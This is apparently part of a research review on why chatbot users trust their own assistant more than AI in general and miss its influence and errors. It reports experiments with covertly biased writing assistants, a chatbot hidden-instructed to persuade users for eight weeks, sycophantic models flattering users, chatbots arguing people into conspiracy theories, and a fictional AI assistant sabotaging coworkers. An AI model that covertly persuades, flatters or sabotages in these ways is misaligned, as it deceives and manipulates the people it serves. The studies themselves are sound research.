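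*From Fixed to Flexible* attributes the difference to trust gained through interaction, but there are other possible explanations. The study had no control group, and 59 of the 60 participants had used chatbots before, so they might have rated any decent chatbot above automation in general before using this one. They had also set the chatbot's personality with eight sliders, so it suited them better than an ordinary product would. And a conversation about a nightmare gives a chatbot few facts to get wrong. The result suggests that people can trust one chatbot more than the category it belongs to, but it doesn't show how often they expect either to make mistakes.

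### What the polls asked

Polls have much larger samples, and commentators often cite them as evidence that people trust AI for themselves but fear its effect on everyone else. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. Pew asked whether AI's impact "over the next 20 years" would be positive or negative, on society and on the respondent personally. Forty per cent expected a negative effect on society and 16 per cent a positive one. For themselves, 31 per cent expected a negative effect and 23 per cent a positive one.

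Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, found a wider difference on jobs. Seventy per cent thought advances in AI would probably lead to "a decrease in the number of job opportunities for people". Only 30 per cent of those with a job were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. These answers are consistent, because a technology that eliminated one job in ten would reduce the number of opportunities while most workers kept their jobs.

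A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in April 2026 found almost no such difference. The pollsters asked whether AI helps or hurts people's daily lives and the respondents' own personal lives:

| Poll | Respondent | Others or society |
|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, effect over 20 years | 31% negative, 23% positive | 40% negative, 16% positive |
| Fox News, effect on life | 30% hurts, 26% helps | 38% hurts, 33% helps |
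| Quinnipiac University, jobs | 30% of workers concerned for own job | 70% expect fewer jobs |

In the Fox News poll, voters who expected harm outnumbered those who expected help by four percentage points for their own lives and by five for other people's. But more voters expected some effect, good or bad, on other people's lives than on their own (71 against 56 per cent). This difference is a third-person perception, and comparing only the balance of harm and help would miss it.

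All three polls compare the respondent with other people, so at most they show a self-other gap. Their questions are also about harm rather than error, and either can occur without the other. For example, an AI system that never made a mistake could still put a translator out of work.

Quinnipiac asked about reliability, but only for AI as a whole. Asked how much of the time they could trust "the information generated by AI", 3 per cent of respondents chose "almost all of the time", 18 per cent "most of the time", 49 per cent "only some of the time" and 27 per cent "hardly ever". In the same poll, 51 per cent said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about. Since only 21 per cent trusted AI information at least most of the time, at least 30 per cent of adults must have used AI for research without trusting it that much. They may check its answers, use it only for unimportant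 questions, or trust their own tool more than AI in general. Only the last would be an own-assistant gap, and the poll can't distinguish it from the other two.

Trust by brand looks more promising. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) is based on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries. On average, 29 per cent said they trusted ChatGPT, 18 per cent Google's Gemini, 12 per cent Microsoft's Copilot and 12 per cent Meta AI. The institute warns that many respondents had not heard of the less popular brands or had no opinion of them. It also gives net trust, the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, and from this one can work out how those with an opinion divide:

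| Brand | Trust | Net trust | Distrust | Trust among those who take a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | +12 | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini | 18% | +7 | 11% | 62% |
| Copilot | 12% | +5 | 7% | 63% |
| Meta AI | 12% | −4 | 16% | 43% |

ChatGPT's lead over Gemini and Copilot disappears among people who have an opinion. (The last column could be off by a few points because the underlying figures are rounded.) People do seem to distinguish between products, since Meta AI does worse, but the published averages don't separate a brand's users from everyone else, so they can't show whether ChatGPT users think better of ChatGPT than Gemini users do.

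The most suggestive comparison comes from the polling company Morning Consult. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) reports that in a May 2026 survey, 37 per cent of Americans trusted AI "a lot" or "some" and 63 per cent "a little" or not at all, a balance of −26. In the company's separate tracking of brands at about the same time, ChatGPT's balance in the United States was +18, which is 44 points higher.

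Much of that difference probably comes from how the questions were worded. For brands, respondents could say they had no opinion, and the next step down from "some" was "not much", which sounds more negative than "a little". The brand question was also about whether the company or product would "do the right thing", which a person may believe of a chatbot even if it makes mistakes. But if even a quarter of the difference remained when the questions matched, Americans would still rate the chatbot they know best noticeably higher than AI in general.

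### When blame spreads

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) found that people thought worse of other chatbots after reading about one that behaved badly, which suggests that they don't fully separate their opinion of one chatbot from their opinion of chatbots in general. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, which harmed its coworkers. In the other, it followed standard procedure and downloaded ordinary software. People who read about the sabotage thought worse of that assistant and of other assistants of the same kind, which they considered more likely to behave immorally, less likely to behave well and less deserving of moral concern. This happened about equally for chatbots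 and humans.

In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The AI's sabotage still lowered their opinion of AIs in general, but the human's sabotage did not lower their opinion of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike. However, the experiment both named the culprit and widened the group being rated, so it does not show which change kept opinions of humans from falling. The wider group seems the more likely reason, since few people would think less of humans in general because of one person's sabotage at work.

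Sabotage differs from error, but Manoli and colleagues also describe earlier research that is closer to error. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 experiments on wrong decisions in government welfare programmes, with more than 3,000 participants. Participants generalised from an AI's failure to other AIs more than from a human's failure to other humans.

These results are compatible with an own-assistant gap, though they seem to count against one. The assistants in Manoli's experiments were fictional, so no participant had a history with them. Suppose a user rates her own assistant at 90 and AI in general at 75, and then reads that another chatbot invented a court case. The story lowers her rating of AI in general by 5 points. If it lowers her assistant's rating by 5 as well, the gap stays at 15. If she decides her assistant would never do such a thing and leaves its rating at 90, the gap grows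 to 20. The experiments measured only the drop for AI in general. If people readily blame AI in general for one chatbot's error but don't blame their own chatbot, they would distrust AI and keep using their assistant as before.

Whether a user applies a story about a stranger's chatbot to her own probably depends on how easily she can tell the two cases apart. She has reason to discount the story if her own chatbot has a long record of good answers, or if she believes the stranger asked a careless question. Many people would find that easy to believe, since Chung and colleagues found that Americans think they use ChatGPT more critically than others do. The story should be harder to dismiss if it involves the same product, or if she uses her chatbot for the same kind of work.

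Users can also blame AI in general for a failure by their own assistant. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), one of eight interviewees said he would "probably not use AI again" if a chatbot were confident and wrong. He was imagining the situation, and people who depend on a tool may be more forgiving when it actually happens. An experiment could test this by telling ChatGPT users about the same failure, attributed to ChatGPT, a rival or an unnamed system, then asking them to rate both their own assistant and AI in general.

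### Experience with one product

An own-assistant gap might come from use alone. People see their own assistant get things right every day but hear about other people's mainly when something has gone wrong. They also count only the errors they notice. If an assistant gives 200 answers and 20 are wrong, a user who spots 5 of the errors will put its accuracy at 97.5 per cent when it is 90. Experience can therefore make someone more confident in an assistant and worse at judging its accuracy. One of Kelley's respondents described checking at first and then stopping, saying "I have become more trusting of its responses". A user who stops checking will notice fewer errors and so find even more reason to trust the assistant.

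The evidence that experience has this effect is mixed. According to *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), frequent users trust ChatGPT more, while people with a deeper technical understanding are more cautious. But frequent users may use it more because they already trusted it. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, five days of friendly conversation with a chatbot did not change trust in AI chatbots (3.30, compared with 3.25 after five days of keeping a journal). Participants did rate the technology as much more empathetic (68 compared with 52).

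Kelley and colleagues' survey shows the same split between warmth and estimated accuracy. People who used generative AI only for personal tasks had 2.3 times the odds of trusting its results as people who did not use it. But users were no less likely than non-users to say that it often makes mistakes, and people who were very familiar with it had 2.6 times the odds of saying so as people who weren't familiar with it at all. Compared with people who found AI useless, those who found it very or extremely useful had about a quarter of the odds of saying that it often makes mistakes. Either finding AI useful makes people overlook its mistakes, or people who encounter few mistakes find it useful.

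So experience seems to raise liking and trust more reliably than it raises estimates of accuracy. This matters for the own-assistant gap because poll respondents who say they trust their assistant could mean that they like it or that they think it is accurate.

### Choosing a tool that suits the work

People may also rate their own assistant higher because they have picked one that is good at their kind of work. Suppose assistant A is right 95 per cent of the time on code and 80 per cent on law, and assistant B is the reverse. Half the users are programmers, who choose A, and half are lawyers, who choose B.

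| | Code | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 95% | 80% |
| Assistant B | 80% | 95% |
| Average of the two | 87.5% | 87.5% |

If everyone knows these figures and rates the assistants for their own work, the programmers and the lawyers both rate their own assistant at 95 and the average assistant at 87.5. Every user then reports a gap of 7.5 points in favor of their own assistant, even though nobody is biased. A and B are equally good overall, so the gap would be zero if the same users rated the assistants on code and law together.

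The size of this honest gap depends on how well people choose. If a fraction q of users pick the assistant that suits their work, the average accuracy users get is 95q + 80(1 − q), and the average gap is

95q + 80(1 − q) − 87.5 = 15q − 7.5

With q = 0.8, the gap is 4.5 points. If people pick at random, q is 0.5 and there is no gap to explain.

People distinguish between tasks. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* found that participants trusted ChatGPT to summarise, write code and retrieve information but not to cite references. There is less evidence that they choose products on this basis. In the Pew survey, 44 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT and 49 per cent had used any chatbot, so about nine in ten chatbot users had used ChatGPT. The Reuters Institute notes that Copilot and Meta AI are built into software people already use. Many users probably have the most famous assistant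 or the one that came with their phone or office programs, so their q may not be far above one half.

A user who correctly judges the gap between his own assistant and AI in general can still be misled when he changes tasks. A programmer who has learned to expect 95 per cent accuracy from A on code will get wrong answers four times as often, or one time in five, when he asks it about his lease. He would not know from his experience with code that he needs to check those answers more carefully.

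### What people mean by "AI"

Users may also rate AI in general lower than their own assistant because they are thinking of something other than chatbots. Pew's survey covers smart speakers, doorbells, thermostats and robot vacuums as well as chatbots and search summaries. Quinnipiac described AI to respondents as technology that lets computers do tasks humans typically do, including making decisions, and then asked about data centres and military targets. A person who trusts her chatbot with a recipe but does not trust AI to choose targets is rating two different things, so the difference between her ratings is not an own-assistant gap in any useful sense.

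In the Morning Consult figures, more Americans expected AI to have a good effect than a bad one over the next five years on healthcare (by 14 points), education (5) and "your daily life" (7). More expected a bad effect on privacy (by 24 points) and on democracy and elections (16). Laughlin concludes that people are positive about AI as a personal tool and negative about it as civic infrastructure. But the balance for "job opportunities for people like you" was also negative, at −8 points, slightly worse than for the American economy, so the results don't fully fit that division.

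Political scientists call a similar puzzle Fenno's paradox. Richard Fenno observed in the 1970s that Americans tended to like their own member of Congress while disapproving of Congress. He argued that voters judge their representative largely by personal style and service to the district, but judge Congress by whether it solves the nation's problems. A chatbot user may likewise judge her assistant by whether it improved her letter, and AI in general by its effects on employment and elections. If so, her more favorable view of the assistant would not imply that she thinks it makes fewer mistakes.

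The parallel is weaker when the comparison is with other chatbots. A representative is one of 435 in the House, so one good member hardly changes the whole, but ChatGPT makes up a large part of what people know as AI chatbots. Let w be the share of all chatbot answers that come from the user's own product. The average accuracy is then w × own + (1 − w) × others, and the true gap is

own − average = (1 − w)(own − others)

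If ChatGPT gave half of all answers and were 10 points more accurate than its rivals, its users could justify a gap of only 5 points. A survey could separate the explanations by asking a random half of respondents about "AI" and the other half about "AI chatbots". If the gap arises because "AI" covers more than chatbots, it should be much smaller in the second group. If it is still large there, users are probably overrating their own assistant or underrating the others, and only a test of the assistants' answers could show which.

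## Whether users notice that a chatbot has influenced them

If a person says that chatbots hardly influence her, surveys of third-person perception cannot show whether she is right, because they do not measure actual influence. Several experiments have measured the influence of chatbots and writing assistants and also asked people what they noticed. But these experiments measure influence on groups, so it is still hard to prove any one person wrong.

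### What a group's shift says about one person

To measure influence, researchers randomly assign some people to a biased chatbot and others to a neutral one or none, then compare the groups' average opinions. Because assignment is random, the groups would otherwise have held similar opinions on average, so a large enough difference must come from the chatbot. Researchers can't make this comparison for one person, because the influence on her is the difference between her opinion after using the chatbot and the opinion she would have held without it, and nobody can observe both.

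An average shift of half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 could mean that everyone moved by half a point, or that a quarter of the group moved by two points and the rest stayed put. If everyone says "it didn't influence me", they are all wrong in the first case, but three quarters of them are right in the second. The average shows only that at least one person in eight moved towards the chatbot's side, since nobody can move more than four points.

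Asking people for their opinions before and after they use a chatbot does not establish whether it influenced them, because answers drift between surveys anyway. Researchers can isolate the influence better for quick judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants said whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed 33 per cent of their answers when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3 per cent when it agreed, so the AI's answer caused nearly all the changes. However, people who deliberately change an answer know they have done so, so this design reveals little about influence that people fail to notice.

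A better test of awareness is to ask both groups what they thought before the experiment, or what they would have thought without the chatbot. The true answers should be about the same in both groups. If people can tell how far they have moved, the answers they give should be about the same too. Any difference that remains is a shift they have not noticed:

unnoticed share = difference in reported earlier opinions ÷ difference in present opinions

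If two groups' opinions are 10 points apart now and the earlier opinions they report are 6 points apart, the groups have missed about 60 per cent of the shift. This measure still describes groups rather than individuals, but it does not depend on people admitting they were influenced, which they may find embarrassing.

### Writing with a biased assistant

The best-known experiments on unnoticed influence use autocomplete, in which an AI suggests continuations as the user writes. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant that was given hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The assistant was built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language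 model.

Afterwards, 45 per cent of those who wrote with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided. The critical assistant shifted opinion about as much in the opposite direction. Both shifts were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual convention.

Jakesch and colleagues also asked whether the suggestions were balanced and whether the assistant had affected the participant's thinking. The answers depended on whether the assistant shared the participant's own view:

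| | Assistant agreed with participant | Assistant disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced | 10% | 30% |
| Thought the assistant had influenced them | 34% | about 20% |

People who disagreed with the assistant were more likely to notice its slant and less likely to think it had influenced them. They may have resisted its influence, since they accepted fewer suggestions. But they may also have assumed that noticing the slant meant it had no effect on them.

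The 66 to 80 per cent who did not report any influence could all have been right, at least about their answers on whether social media is good. The favourable assistant raised the share who called it good by ten percentage points, which requires only ten people in a hundred to have changed their answer, and at least twenty in a hundred said the assistant had influenced them. The questions about influence were also imprecise. Participants rated whether the assistant "inspired or changed my thinking and argument", and someone who borrowed a phrase without changing her mind could reasonably have answered either way.

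Another question, described in the methods, gives stronger evidence that people missed their own shift. At the end, the researchers asked participants what they had thought of social media before the task. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions alike, yet the opinions they recalled differed by 14 per cent of a standard deviation, in line with the assistant each group had used. The shift itself was about 20 per cent, which suggests that people remembered roughly two thirds of it as something they had already believed. This estimate is rough, because both figures are small and uncertain, but it does not rely on the ambiguous question about influence.

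Some of the same researchers later ran a larger test, with 2,582 participants across two experiments, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments most fully. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided, one received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and one read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing.

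People with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. Reading the list had a smaller effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words. These people chose to refuse the suggestions, so the comparison between them and everyone who wrote unaided is not fully random. But in the 2023 experiment, the people who turned down suggestions were mainly those who disagreed with the assistant. If that was also true here, the comparison would understate the assistant's influence on those who refused.

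In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks in advance and then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now built on GPT-4, leaned left or right depending on the topic. On average, participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not move.

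Few people noticed any influence. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of participants who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Dolan reports that most denied that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments. The suggestions were one-sided by design, so they were not balanced, though a participant could sensibly have found them reasonable. The denials are harder to judge, because an average shift of half a point proves only that at least about one person in eight moved. Many of the denials may therefore be true.

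Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to resist the assistant if they knew it was biased. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before they wrote and told others right after. Neither reduced the shift, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". The result casts doubt on the hope that awareness will protect users, but it concerns one kind of warning about one kind of tool. Telling people that a chatbot is intended to persuade them does reduce persuasion, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026).

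The experiments were not designed to show why opinions changed. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or found the assistant's arguments easier to recall. In each case, the new opinion would feel like the writer's own. The experiments measured opinions only shortly after people wrote, so the shift may fade.

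### Checking for agreement instead of influence

Interviews help explain why people miss this kind of influence. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then replayed each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking at each step. Suggestions appeared a second or two after the writers paused, often before they had worked out what to say next. They would stop composing, read the suggestion and ask themselves whether they agreed with it.

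Whether users agree with a chatbot's suggestions is a poor test of whether the suggestions influenced them. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". He could have had good reason to approve every sentence and still have ended up with a different essay from the one he planned. Writers also felt in control because they could delete what they had accepted. One admitted that he had moved away from his original neutral stance but said, "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back".

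Bhat and colleagues also analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. The more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it, even in the parts they typed themselves. This may be partly because autocomplete continues what the writer has begun, so the writer's topic shapes the suggestions. But the link also fits what the interviewees described, and it would explain how people who accept no suggestions can still be influenced.

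A user who correctly checks each sentence for errors can still miss a slant built from true statements. To catch it, the user would have to notice what the assistant left out, but people who let the assistant supply the ideas have little to compare them with. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, which at least gives him something to compare with its answers.

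### Estimating one's own shift and other people's

To find out whether users misjudge a chatbot's influence on themselves or on others, researchers would randomly assign people to talk to a biased or a neutral chatbot. They would then ask each person how much the conversation had shifted their own views and those of the average participant, and compare both estimates with the measured shift. Experiments that do all of this for chatbots are hard to find, although S. Chung and colleagues did something similar for opinion polls.

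*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) comes closest to addressing whether users notice a chatbot's influence. American participants read a transcript in which ChatGPT argued for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then answered a version of that dilemma, known as the trolley problem. ChatGPT had given both answers when the researchers asked it essentially the same question several times. The advice swayed people, and when the sacrifice meant pushing a stranger off a bridge, it changed which answer the majority gave.

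Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but they thought this was true of only 67 per cent of the other participants. They showed this third-person perception even though they had just received advice that measurably influenced the group. Seventy-nine per cent also considered themselves more ethical than the others.

Krügel and colleagues then compared the judgements people said they would have made without advice. These differed according to the advice people had read, by about as much as the actual judgements did. If people had been able to discount the advice's influence, there would have been little difference. By the formula above, the unnoticed share was close to 100 per cent when the advice came from ChatGPT.

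This shows that participants could not say which of them the advice had swayed, but it does not show that 80 per cent was too high. In a hypothetical case, there are two groups of 100 people, and half of each group would approve of the sacrifice without advice. After advice for it, 65 approve in one group, and after advice against it, 35 approve in the other. If nobody moved away from the advice, 15 people in each group changed their judgement and 85 did not. If 20 people in each group, picked at random, then say they would otherwise have judged differently, reversing their judgements gives approval figures of 59 and 41, which are still 18 points apart. In this case, 80 per cent say the advice made no difference to them when the true figure is 85, so the group overstates the advice's influence, even though many individuals are wrong about whether it swayed them.

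Other reasons for caution are that participants read one transcript instead of talking to ChatGPT themselves, and that the analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited. The researchers had decided in advance to keep only those who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, and people who forgot the advice may have been less influenced by it. In a follow-up, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found that ChatGPT's advice changed some decisions but did not change others, particularly those based on negative emotions. A person who says the advice would not have changed her answer may therefore be right about only some questions.

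People's reports about their own conversations do contain some information. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 randomly assigned combinations of AI model and conversation type. Attitudes moved more in the combinations where participants said they had learned more, with a correlation of .87 across the 15. So the average of many self-reports can help identify the more persuasive chatbots, even if no single report is reliable. In a second study, reported learning correlated almost as strongly with changes in attitude, but not with changes in what people did.

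### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy may be harder to notice than a biased suggestion because it pushes people in the direction they already lean. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also ran three experiments on the effects of sycophancy, with 2,405 participants. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes two of these experiments in detail.

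In one study, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict in which an online community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that sided with either the narrator or the community. In the other study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of conversation. The model was instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

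| Agreeable compared with critical AI | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right the person felt, 1 to 7 | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair the conflict, 1 to 7 | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |

People also trusted the agreeable version 6 to 9 per cent more. So those who became surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise thought they had received better advice. Some described the AI as "objective" or "fair", about as often for the agreeable version as for the critical one.

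There was no neutral version, so it is unclear how much of this was due to flattery. In the experiment on real conflicts, the critical AI had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the one-point difference may have arisen because this AI made users feel guilty, and part of the difference in ratings may have arisen because users disliked being scolded. The results do show that users gave higher ratings to the version that left them surer of themselves, and that their descriptions of its fairness did not reveal that it was flattering them.

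Cheng and colleagues did not ask people how much the AI had influenced them, but a user could understandably answer "not at all". Suppose she thinks she was mostly right in a quarrel, and the chatbot agrees. Her opinion hardly changes, so she has little change to notice. The chatbot has still influenced her, because she would have apologized the next day if a friend had told her she was being unfair.

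Even when people know that their opinion has changed, they may not know whether the chatbot informed or misled them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had a chatbot argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 participants, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

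Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally biased. This may be fair, since both argued one side of a question, but it means the rating could not distinguish misled users from well-informed ones. The other ratings were misleading for this purpose, because people whom the chatbot had argued into a conspiracy theory thought its arguments were stronger, and their trust in AI rose more.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) offers similar evidence. Participants found the chatbot that shifted their moral judgements no more convincing than a control chatbot. The experiment had only 53 participants, though, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

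### Text that misrepresents its writer

Some influence changes what other people think a writer believes rather than what she believes. Writers would presumably catch this more easily, because they can compare the text with their own opinions. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,501 British adults. Each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. For each proposal, an AI also wrote a paragraph from the writer's rating, notes or finished text, and the writer then edited it until it reflected her opinion.

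Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, and usually changed very little. In 63 per cent of cases they preferred it to their own. But about 10,000 readers, who did not know which paragraphs came from an AI, rated the same writers as more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more politically extreme (by 4.5 points) when they read the AI-assisted versions. Most writers said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme.

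To test whether writers preferred the AI text because they had not noticed the AI's influence, the researchers showed some of 669 new writers a notice before they edited and again before they chose. One notice, for example, said that AI "tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably does not explain the preference. That conclusion holds for ignorance about AI in general, but a writer can believe that AI tends to exaggerate and still see no exaggeration in the paragraph in front of her, much as a user can distrust AI while trusting her own assistant.

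A further experiment gives better evidence that writers accepted the exaggeration because they liked the qualities that came with it. When the researchers selected AI paragraphs that stayed closer to the writer's own position, the exaggeration fell by about half, but writers preferred the AI's text in 49 per cent of cases, down from 59 per cent. The selected paragraphs also made writers seem less clear, confident and knowledgeable than the ordinary AI paragraphs did.

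Another limitation is that the researchers treated the writer's own paragraph as the undistorted version, although someone who writes badly may sound less sure than she is. The AI changed readers' impressions most where the writer's own text was weak. About half of the writers who preferred the AI's version said it reflected their opinion better, and some of them may have been right. The comparison is probably fair for an average writer, but it cannot show that any particular person approved a text that misrepresented her.

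### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Nearly all these experiments showed people a biased answer and measured the effect soon afterwards. They don't establish whether ordinary users see such answers often enough to be influenced. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, participants trusted it more than AI in general, though they may not have expected it to be more accurate.

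For the next eight weeks, one group used a version of the chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
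|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in the impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

The covert effect was small partly because people rarely encountered the argument. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the argument, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even among people who did encounter it, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

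Participants also noticed more than those in the autocomplete experiments did. People found even the covert version slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but their trust in it did not fall. Noticing did not make people immune to persuasion, since the open conversation was by far the most obvious attempt to persuade them and still had ten times the effect.

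In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people were assigned to read or debate an opinionated chatbot's views on a controversial topic. Their stated opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's views moved towards theirs.

So when users say "it hardly affects me", they are probably right about hidden attempts in everyday use to change their view of a policy. The statement would have been true for the 40 per cent who never saw the argument. If users also think that such attempts strongly affect other people, they are overestimating that effect.

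Users may still be wrong about chatbots as a whole. Political subjects are rare in ordinary conversations, but people bring up their own quarrels and drafts, which gives a chatbot the chance to flatter them or make a slanted suggestion. On the same service, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Participants' opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. An influence that is negligible for nearly every user can also matter in total. If one voter in a hundred changes sides, the other ninety-nine are right to say that they were not influenced, but the result of a close election could still change.

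The experiment also could not measure any influence an ordinary chatbot has, because the comparison groups used one too. If eight weeks with any chatbot made people more confident, or more inclined to see a quarrel their own way, this would have happened in every group, so comparing the groups would not have revealed it. Measuring it would require a group that agreed to go without a chatbot for the same eight weeks.

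## How users miss errors in chatbot answers

Researchers can study how people miss factual errors by planting a wrong answer, or waiting for one to occur, and counting how many people accept it. It is harder to tell whether a chatbot has misled someone about the death penalty, because people disagree on the right answer.

### Omission and commission

Research on automation bias distinguishes two ways of missing an error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. A commission error is following an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

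Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to look over her lease. If the chatbot fails to mention that the landlord can double the rent after a year, and she signs, she has made an omission error. If it tells her she can leave with one month's notice when the lease requires three, and she plans her move around that, she has made a commission error.

To catch the commission error, the tenant has to think to check the notice period, find the clause, see that the figures differ, and believe the lease over the chatbot. She could fail at the last step if the chatbot gave a convincing reason why the clause did not apply to her. The omission is harder to catch because it gives her no statement to check. She will find the rent clause only if she reads the lease herself, which is the work she wanted the chatbot to do.

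### An experiment in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on both kinds of error in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

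| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | — |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Even so, students with the aid did better overall. They gained 11.2 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events, or 0.127 per event, and lost 6.2 on the 12 faulty ones, or 0.516 per event. If f is the share of events on which the aid fails, its benefits and costs balance when

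0.127 × (1 − f) = 0.516 × f

which gives f ≈ 0.20. The aid would therefore have had to fail on about one event in five before the students were better off without it. This assumes that they would have relied on a worse aid just as much, which is doubtful.

The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underrated its reliability. On average they thought that it announced events correctly 81 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, and they underrated its instructions by about as much. So a user who underrates a chatbot's reliability may still accept its errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives some of Skitka's suggested reasons: people like to save effort, they do less when they share a task, even with a computer, and they tend to defer to computers as authorities. The experiment did not test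 which of these reasons applied.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display showed a false message about an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them before the flight that five other indicators of a fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

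Adding a second person does not seem to help. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because it mainly taught people to double-check instructions, and with an omission there is no instruction to check.

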